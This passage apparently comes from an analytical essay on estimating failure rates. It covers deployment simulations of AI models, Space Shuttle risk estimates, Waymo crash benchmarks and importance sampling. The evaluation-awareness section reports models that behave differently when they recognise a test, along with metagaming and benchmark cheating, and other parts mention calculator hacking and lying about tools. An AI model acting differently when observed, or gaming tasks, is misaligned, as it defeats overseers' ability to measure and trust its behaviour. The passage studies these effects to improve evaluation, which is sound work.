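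A much simpler forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Splitting the behaviours this way favours the simulation, because the old rate is certain to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for the first group, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will be in that group. But developers most need to know about large changes, which the old rate can't predict.

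Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. They improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two errors, including a mistyped rate for fabricated facts (74 instead of 267.7) that had made the simulation look better than it was. For six of nine kinds of content, the corrected simulation's rates were closer to the observed rates than those estimated from hard prompts were (p = 0.047). They say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

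The forecasts and the rates measured after release also came from the same graders. If a grader misses half of all lies before release, it will probably miss half after release too. The forecast could then match the measured rate while both were half the true rate.

### Changed conversations and unfaithful environments

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the live one. To separate these effects, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation, and R the real rate. Then

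F/R = (F/S) × (S/R)

F and S come from the same model and environment, so F/S measures the effect of changed conversations. S and R come from the same model and the same mix of conversations, so S/R measures the effect of the environment. The two errors can cancel out, so the forecast will be exactly right if one ratio is 2 and the other is 1/2.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the live service's. They have since changed it.

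Given this result, each case in the deployment distribution should include the tools as well as the prompt, because calculator hacking also depends on the browser tool and how it is set up. Evaluators who copy users' prompts exactly but get the tools wrong measure a failure rate over a different reference class.

Tools are a bigger problem for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A coding task may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and outside services. Evaluators often can't recreate all of these files and services, and giving an unreleased model access to the live ones could cause the damage they are trying to predict.

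Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They had another model compare the real end of a session with a simulated one and pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access. The sample included only sessions for which the researchers had the complete code, so other kinds of agent work may be harder to simulate.

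The age of the conversations matters too. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, although the largest variations were between releases. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to its models may explain some of this. The researchers drew conversations from a long period to get broader coverage, but they now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. Adding older conversations reduces variance, but it adds bias if people now use the system differently.

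### Public data and missing traffic

Outside evaluators can't usually see a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. With 100,000 of these conversations for each new model, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

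On average, WildChat did surprisingly well for data that was two to three years old, but its accuracy varied greatly between behaviours. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five models. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

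Even OpenAI's private data covered only part of the deployment distribution. Apart from the Codex experiment, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, and the API through which other companies' software uses the models. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which their system couldn't process.

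If the excluded traffic makes up a share s of all use, the overall failure rate is

(1 − s) × p_included + s × p_excluded

and the simulation estimates only p_included. Suppose that 30% of the traffic is missing and fails three times as often as the rest. The overall rate is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 times the measured one. The check after release wouldn't reveal this, because the researchers filtered the real conversations in the same way. A forecast can be accurate for the filtered traffic and still be too low for the service as a whole.

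### When a model recognises a test

A test with the right mix of cases can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify finished conversations as tests or real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task.

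| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Conventional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% |

The classifier also recognised about 99% or more of the conventional coding and mathematics tests. The clues were often simple, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. When it misclassified real use as a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

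By these measures, replayed chats look much more like real use than conventional tests do. But the table covers only one model replying to its own past chats, and agent tasks may be harder to disguise as real use. OpenAI warned in December 2026 that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal to a model that its environment is artificial, and that newer models are better at detecting these inconsistencies.

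Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, although people usually expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. The news site Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the details. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the real cases came from Codex logs. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test attempts and 5% to 24% of real ones, depending on the model.

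The gap seems to depend on what a model thinks the test is for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that the task was an evaluation, the results did not change significantly. Telling them the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

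This experiment is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose affect behaviour. The size of the gap between test and use is less certain because the researchers could only roughly match test cases to real ones. In its December statement, OpenAI said that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, but that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, although it overestimated failure rates in production.

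Other models behave better when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), which tests AI models that control robots, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Adding a statement that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The statement revealed both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured, so this result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

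Awareness distorts an overall failure rate in the same way as any other difference in the mix of cases. If a model suspects a test in 20% of episodes and its unsafe rates are those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the test gives a rate of

0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%

when the rate without any suspicion would be 39%. If the model suspected a test every time, the measured rate would be 24%. This assumes that the suspicion itself changes the model's behaviour. The episodes that look most like tests may simply be easier to handle safely.

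Awareness of being tested can raise or lower a failure rate, so evaluators can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being in an evaluation during tests and during real use, but notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Even a reliable count of awareness wouldn't show its effect. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found signs that awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Evaluators can answer that question directly by comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

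### The cost of measuring rare failures

Testing in proportion to use takes an extremely long time when failures are rare. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993 about software that controls aircraft, for which a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure to support that claim at 95% confidence. One computer would take about 342,000 years, and a thousand running at once would take 342. Butler and Finelli added that engineers can't avoid the problem by running several versions of the program side by side, because they would have to show that the versions don't fail together.

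Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year by a different route. Suppose we begin by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then watch a program run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

For s = t, this is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure gives only an even chance of another thousand without one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the problem was still unsolved almost 30 years later.

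The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that the cars' rate was no higher, they would need to cover

−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

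without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires some 96 deaths.

Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo, a self-driving car company, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. They add that developers keep updating their cars and moving them to new places, so the early miles may come from a system that no longer exists. AI models change even faster. OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.1 conversations covers only four weeks, because GPT-5.2 came out two days after the sample ended.

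Deployment simulation can reliably detect only much more common failures. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least 2.86 times in 100,000 replies. They assumed the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in roughly 700,000 samples. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

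The rule of three would give a bound of 0.43 in 100,000 for the same sample. Their threshold is almost seven times higher because it requires ten occurrences instead of one and allows for several new behaviours. The audit found nothing new, but a behaviour with a rate just below the threshold could still occur about 280 times a month in a service the size of the invented assistant. For behaviours already on the list, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages.

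Even with these limits, tests can measure the rates of many important failures. GPT-5.4's measured rate of calculator hacking was 35.2 per 100,000 replies. Estimating a rate to within 50% takes about 15 failures, which would require some 43,000 replies in this case. Unsafe responses about self-harm, at 3.7 per 100,000, would require about 405,000 replies. Replaying conversations is also much easier to scale than driving cars, since a developer can run many copies of a model at once.

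Estimating the rate of the rarest failures over the cases expected in use takes a large test. A smaller test can be enough for a different set of cases, but it measures a different rate, so it doesn't answer the operator's question any better.

Evaluators can reduce the amount of testing by using what they already know about the system. Zhao and colleagues propose a cautious way to do this. Suppose engineers have confidence θ, before any road tests, that a car meets a very strict target ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. They want to show that its death rate is no higher than a looser limit p. The method considers every set of prior beliefs that agrees with θ and uses the least favourable one. If the car drives n miles without a death, that one puts a belief of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence that the car meets the limit is then

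θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np))

Taking the human death rate as p, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence in the strict target before testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Engineers who start with 90% confidence need about a quarter of the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and those who start with 10% need considerably more. The two kinds of 95% confidence don't mean quite the same thing, because Kalra and Paddock's calculation doesn't use prior beliefs. The saving depends on how good the evidence for θ is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the design of the car's machine-learning software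 correct.

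## Counting over a narrower class of similar cases

Zhao and colleagues keep every kind of driving in the count and use other evidence to shorten the test. Engineers can also use what they know to leave out cases unlike the one they are judging. The argument for this is strong, because an overall failure rate may include data from old designs that nobody will use again, or from conditions the system will never operate in, and these data bias the estimate.

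A car maker estimating how often its current brakes fail has no reason to include a design it scrapped ten years ago. Excluding the old design follows Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but it leaves fewer cases. A less obvious danger is that whoever narrows the class often hopes for a low failure rate, and can usually find some reason not to count a particular failure.

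### Solid rockets and the Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle launched with two solid-fuel booster rockets. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters. The vehicle broke apart and all seven people on board died.

The physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission report on the Challenger accident. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

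For the boosters, the disagreement was largely about which earlier rockets to count. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had gone through the record of solid rocket flights. Feynman started from Ullian's count and considered what might reasonably lower the rate:

| Estimated failure rate | What the estimate leaves out | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 25 per rocket (121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights) | Nothing | None needed |
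| About 1 in 50 per rocket | The first few flights of each new design | Engineers find and correct design errors on these flights |
| Below 1 in 100 per rocket | Rockets built without special care | Better parts and inspection should prevent some failures |
| 1 in 100,000 per Shuttle flight (managers) | All uncrewed rockets | Crewed flights are supposed to be far more reliable |

The first exclusion, of early flights, halves the rate. It is reasonable because new designs fail more often, and anyone can tell before a launch whether a design is new. But Feynman says only that 1 in 50 "might be" more reasonable, and he doesn't say how many early flights or failures it excludes. The 1 in 50 figure also applies only to mature rockets. The Shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident, and its engineers were still trying to solve a known problem with the booster joints.

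Feynman's figure of 1 in 100 is a judgement about how much extra care would help, since he cites no group of carefully built rockets with that record. He thought 1 in 1,000 probably could not be achieved with the technology of the time. These rates are for one rocket, and a Shuttle had two boosters, so a rate of 1 in 50 per booster means about 1 in 25 per flight.

NASA's managers set the rocket record aside because it came from uncrewed flights. They argued that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. It is reasonable to count crewed flights separately, but the managers had very few of them. By the rule of three, 24 Shuttle flights without a loss give an upper bound of 1 in 8 on the failure rate. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have taken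 300,000 flights without a loss.

A more careful way to narrow the class is to ask how the new system differs from the old ones and whether each difference should raise or lower the rate. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, which reviewed NASA's methods after the accident, suggests this for the boosters in *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. The committee also started from 1 in 50 per motor, and compared the Shuttle's joints with those of an older rocket, the Titan III. The Shuttle's joint had a second sealing ring, which pointed to a lower failure rate, but the shape of its insulation pointed to a higher one. NASA's managers had considered only a difference that favoured the Shuttle.

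The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. That is a loss rate of 1 in 68 missions, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is well inside the interval. If the managers' figure had been correct, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

The flight record gives less information about the boosters alone, because Columbia was lost to damage from a piece of foam and doesn't count as a booster failure. One failure in 270 boosters gives an interval for the failure rate from about 1 in 10,700 to 1 in 49. Feynman's 1 in 50 is at the pessimistic end, and 30 years of flights are not enough to tell whether he was right to doubt that boosters could reach 1 in 1,000.

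### Faults that engineers expect to have fixed

People often discount a failure because engineers have since fixed its cause. Feynman's figures for the Shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines show how much this can matter. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this was equivalent to 16 failures in 500 single-engine missions, or about 1 in 31.

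Thirteen of the failures occurred in the first 125,000 seconds and only three in the next 125,000. Counting only the later period gives 3 failures in 250 missions, or about 1 in 83. This is a fair way to narrow the class because it drops the early successes along with the early failures.

Feynman accepted that engineers had apparently solved many of the problems, but warned that some repairs might have missed the true cause. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise, which gives a rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the risk from problems that engineers knew about and hadn't solved. This was one-sixth of the rate in the later period, so he was already assuming considerable improvement. NASA's managers claimed a rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who reported to them, estimated 1 in 300.

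After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the booster joint and flew 110 more missions without a booster failure. The 220 redesigned boosters on those missions give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/220, or 1 in 73. Deleting the Challenger failure because NASA had fixed the joint would instead give 269 boosters without a failure and a bound of 1 in 90, but that count would keep the old joint's 49 successes while discarding its only failure.

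Selection was more direct in the case of the main engines' turbine blades. NASA's original rule required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the period to be certified. When cracks appeared in the blades of one turbine after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. Defenders of this limit called it cautious, because another turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks and half of that was 1,900. Their argument relied on the one turbine that had done well. Two others had run for at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them.

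NASA then counted only blades that broke completely as failures, not those that cracked. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He allowed that the change might be justified if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades and none had broken, but he didn't think this was enough to be sure.

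### The Challenger O-rings

The joint that leaked relied on O-rings, thin rubber rings that sealed the gaps between segments of the booster. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings or slipped past them. The evening before the launch, staff from NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, held a three-hour teleconference about the forecast temperature of 31°F (about −1°C). The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F.

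Cherry, in *Challenger*, a statistics handout from the University of Waterloo, reprints Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley's account of the discussion. The participants had a chart of the seven flights with damage to the O-rings in these joints. The coldest flight had the most damaged rings, but the warmest had the second most and the flights between them had one each. The points formed a U, and many participants concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. The chart's makers had left out flights without damage because they thought those flights contributed no information.

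The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident put the undamaged flights back:

| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

The seven damaged flights were split almost evenly between cold and warm launches. But there had been five times as many warm launches, so an even split meant that cold ones were far more dangerous. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been

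7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. The pattern does hold for another measure, the temperature of the air. According to the Commission's findings in the Los Angeles Times (1986), 4 of 21 launches at 61°F or above had damage, compared with every launch below 61°F.

Selecting cases by their outcome hides a cause because it removes the comparison that would reveal it. Among damaged flights the rate of damage is 100% at every temperature. Bayes' theorem shows what is missing:

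P(damage | cold) = P(cold | damage) × P(damage) / P(cold)

The chart of damaged flights gave only the first term on the right, 4/7. The other two, 7/24 and 4/24, require a count of all the flights. The three terms together give a probability of damage of 1 for cold launches, and the same calculation gives 3/20 for warm ones.

The chart did show how many rings were damaged on each flight, which is some evidence about temperature, but that evidence was very fragile because there were only seven points. Cherry suggests that if the warmest flight had damaged one ring instead of two, people might have seen the correct relation even without the missing flights. Some participants had other reasons for concern. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued from the physical evidence that temperature mattered. According to *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of the Commission's report,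 Thiokol first advised against launching below 53°F, and its engineers continued to object after their managers reversed this advice.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from 23 earlier flights to estimate what a fuller analysis could have predicted. They used logistic regression to fit a curve showing how the probability of damage changes with temperature. They estimated at least a 13% probability of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced the estimate to about 2%.

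The review panel's analysis shows how such a model works. Its equation for the probability p that hot gas erodes the main O-ring of one joint, at a temperature of t degrees Fahrenheit, was approximately

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

This gives a probability of erosion per joint of 13% at 60°F and 95% at 31°F. In the flight data, gas slipped past about 29% of eroded rings, so the probability of both erosion and a gas leak at 31°F is 0.95 × 0.29, or 28% per joint. A disaster also required the backup ring to fail. No backup ring had failed in flight, so the panel had to use engineering judgement to estimate the probability of that failure.

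These estimates are much less certain than the relation between cold and damage. Nobody had launched a Shuttle within 22 degrees of the forecast temperature, so the narrowest relevant class was empty and the model's estimates were extrapolations. The panel's 90% interval for erosion at 31°F ran from 50% to 100%. Even the lower end was a bad sign for the launch, and the flights at 66°F and above were clearly a poor guide to it.

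Evaluators can make the same mistake with one failure at a time. Suppose 1,000 test runs of an AI system produce 10 failures. The evaluators find that the network was slow in six of the failures and discard those six as unrepresentative. The failure rate drops from 1% to 4 in 994, or 0.4%. But the network might also have been slow in 594 of the successful runs. Removing all 600 slow runs would leave 4 failures in 400, which is 1% again. In that case, slow runs failed no more often than the others, and the rate dropped only because the evaluators had checked just the failures for a slow network.

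Evaluators can define a narrower class by temperature or network speed because they can record both for successes and failures, ideally before they know the outcome. They can't define it by the outcome itself, or by an explanation that people look for only after a failure. METR's estimate of 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar weakness because it excluded cheating, which is something the model did during the attempt.

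Hoping that a system has improved is also a poor reason to exclude its failures. If engineers have changed a part, they can start a new count from the date of the change, which excludes the old successes as well as the old failures. The new count may be too small to support much of a claim, as it was for the redesigned boosters, but it will cover only the current design.

### Human drivers as a benchmark for driverless cars

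Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, compares its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers. The company knows how far its cars have driven and how often they have crashed. The human rate is harder to establish, because it depends on which drivers, roads and crashes one counts.

The national average includes lorries, motorcycles and rural highways. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, calculated benchmark crash rates for human drivers in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They kept only cars and light trucks or vans, and only surface streets, since driverless taxis were not yet carrying passengers on motorways without a human at the wheel. An analyst can know the location, vehicle type and road type before a crash. They also separated crashes into seven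 levels of severity, from any property damage to death. Severity is an outcome, but here it defines what counts as a failure, and the same definition applies to humans and driverless cars.

Each restriction has to apply to the miles as well as the crashes. Suppose a county has 100 crashes in 100 million miles of driving, with 10 of the crashes and 30 million of the miles on motorways. The rate on surface streets is 90 crashes in 70 million miles, or 1.29 per million miles. An analyst who removed the motorway crashes but not the motorway miles would get 0.9. Scanlon and colleagues also warn against mixing rates that count crashes with rates that count crashed vehicles. If every crash involved two vehicles, the vehicle rate would be twice the crash rate.

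The choice of city changes the human rate considerably. In late 2025 Waymo gave these rates of crashes with a serious injury or death, per million miles:

| Location | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Los Angeles | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| San Francisco | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| All locations | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The human rate of serious crashes in San Francisco is almost four times that in Phoenix. Waymo's cars in San Francisco had about 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers there, but only 80% fewer than they would be expected to have at the Phoenix human rate. A benchmark that covers several cities also has to weight each city's human rate by the share of miles driven there. A company that drove half its miles in Phoenix and half in San Francisco should compare itself with a human rate of about 0.25, but that figure would fall to 0.13 if 90% of its miles were in Phoenix.

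Unreported crashes can make an even larger difference. Driverless car companies have to report any contact that causes damage, however slight, while many human drivers never call the police about a dented bumper. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with non-fatal injuries are not reported to police. To correct for this, an analyst divides the police figures by 0.4 and 0.68, which multiplies them by 2.5 and about 1.5. Another study estimated that 84% of property-damage crashes go unreported, which would raise the first multiplier to 6.25. Comparisons of fatal crashes need no such correction, but comparisons of minor crashes depend heavily on it.

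The age of the cars matters less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises Di Lillo and colleagues' comparison of insurance claims, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This implies that drivers of the newest cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general.

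A mismatch in road type can account for most of an apparent safety benefit. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examines one manufacturer's claim that its cars crashed 43% less often with a higher level of automation than with a lower one. Drivers used the two systems on motorways to different extents, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 10%. As recently as March 2026, Waymo's safety page limited its comparison to surface streets. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since built separate benchmarks for motorways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, which Waymo will need as more of its driving moves there.

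The latest results still favour Waymo by a wide margin. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types, with the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. By the end of 2025 the total had reached 170.7 million miles, and Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* reports that the company claimed 92% fewer serious crashes. At a human rate of 0.21 per million miles, people would have had about 36 such crashes over that distance, so a 92% reduction implies about three. With so few crashes, the reduction could plausibly be from 76% to 98%.

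Critics focus on the benchmark. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) accepts that crashes per mile are a better measure than raw counts, but argues that the comparison is valid only if the benchmark matches the roads, places and operating conditions. Matching by county still leaves many differences in where and when cars drive. Taxis may spend more time than other cars on busy central streets or out late at night, which would make the human benchmark too low for them, or they may avoid bad weather, which would make it too high. Scanlon and his co-authors also work for Waymo, so the company has helped choose the standard for judging its own cars. However, they used public data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation with other choices.

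These objections matter less when the difference is large. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* covers 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, over which Waymo's cars had 13 crashes that set off an airbag. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 78. The benchmark would have to be six times too high to erase that difference, and the gap between San Francisco and Phoenix is smaller than that. An error of that size is unlikely because the benchmark already accounts for the city. Waymo's earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 55% fewer police-recorded crashes. A benchmark 2.2 times too high would erase that result, so it is much more vulnerable to a poorly matched benchmark.

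Waymo has driven too few miles to say much about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had fewer than two fatal accidents over the 170.7 million miles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues' *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* gives human rates for 50 urban areas, divided by kind of road, type of crash and time. These divisions make it easier to choose the right human rate, but each one leaves fewer of Waymo's miles to compare with that rate.

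Counting only crashes can still be useful if the question is about crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, given that they crash at all. This requires no mileage, so it can include every company that reports to the regulator, even those that don't publish how far they drive. But the share of a type can rise while its rate falls. Suppose that 10% of human crashes are of one type, and that driverless cars have 60% fewer of these and 80% fewer crashes overall. The type's share of crashes would then be

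0.10 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.20

or twice as high as for human drivers, although passengers would be much less likely to have such a crash on any given mile. An engineer deciding what to fix next could use the share, but a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a human driver would need the rate.

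## Testing dangerous cases more often and correcting the rate

Narrowing a reference class saves testing effort by leaving cases out, so the resulting rate applies only to the cases that remain. Evaluators who need the failure rate over the whole deployment distribution can instead test dangerous cases far more often than those cases occur in use, then weight each failure to correct for the oversampling. This finds more failures for the same effort without excluding any kind of case.

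DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* illustrates this with one car following another. At most combinations of speed and distance, the second car can stop in time even if the first brakes hard. Collisions happen only near the edge of safe operation, which a random sample of normal driving rarely includes. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, uses a statistical model to find that edge, runs many tests there, and then corrects the estimated failure rate for this extra testing.

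### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the share of case x in use and q(x) its share in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the case ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate over the deployment distribution is

p = Σ p(x) f(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x) × f(x) × p(x)/q(x) = E_q[f(x) × p(x)/q(x)]

where E_q means the average over cases drawn from the test distribution. Evaluators can therefore draw n cases from q, add up p(x)/q(x) for the cases that fail, and divide by n. Statisticians call this importance sampling. A case that is 50 times as common in the test as in use gets a weight of 1/50.

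The derivation's one condition is that q(x) is above zero for every case that occurs in use and can fail. If the test can never draw some of these cases, the sum omits their failures, and the estimate will be too low on average no matter how many tests the evaluators run.

Long tasks make up 1% of the invented assistant's requests. Suppose evaluators test it on 5,000 ordinary requests and 5,000 long tasks, each set drawn at random from requests of that kind.

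| Kind of request | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Each failure adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 19.8 in 100,000 |
| Long task | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.2 in 100,000 |

If five long tasks fail and no ordinary request does, the raw failure rate is 5 in 10,000. The corrected rate is 5 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is close to the true rate of 1.1 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about 100 long tasks and would show no failures about 90% of the time.

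### Why one unexpected failure matters so much

A single failure among the ordinary requests would raise the estimate from 1 to about 21 in 100,000, nearly 20 times the true rate. This would happen in about one test in 200. The method is still unbiased, because the estimates from the other 199 tests are slightly too low on average and balance the one that is far too high. But evaluators usually run only one test, so they can't rely on these errors averaging out.

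The variance of the estimate is approximately

Σ wᵢ²pᵢ/nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of tests in stratum i. Ordinary requests cause only 9% of the failures in use, but they account for 91% of this variance. The total is still about a fifth of the variance from 10,000 random requests.

The evaluators could do slightly better by testing fewer long tasks. The variance is lowest when nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√pᵢ, which here gives about 7,600 ordinary requests and 2,400 long tasks. This split would reduce the variance to about a sixth of what random sampling gives. Raising the share of long tasks from 1% to 24% lowers the variance, but raising it further to 50% increases it again.

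Oversampling can also raise the upper bound on the overall failure rate. If 5,000 ordinary requests produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 60 in 100,000 for such requests, which could add 59 in 100,000 to the overall rate. A random sample of 10,000 requests without a failure would give an upper bound of 30 in 100,000 on the overall rate. Anyone who relies on the corrected estimate of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs other evidence that ordinary requests are safe.

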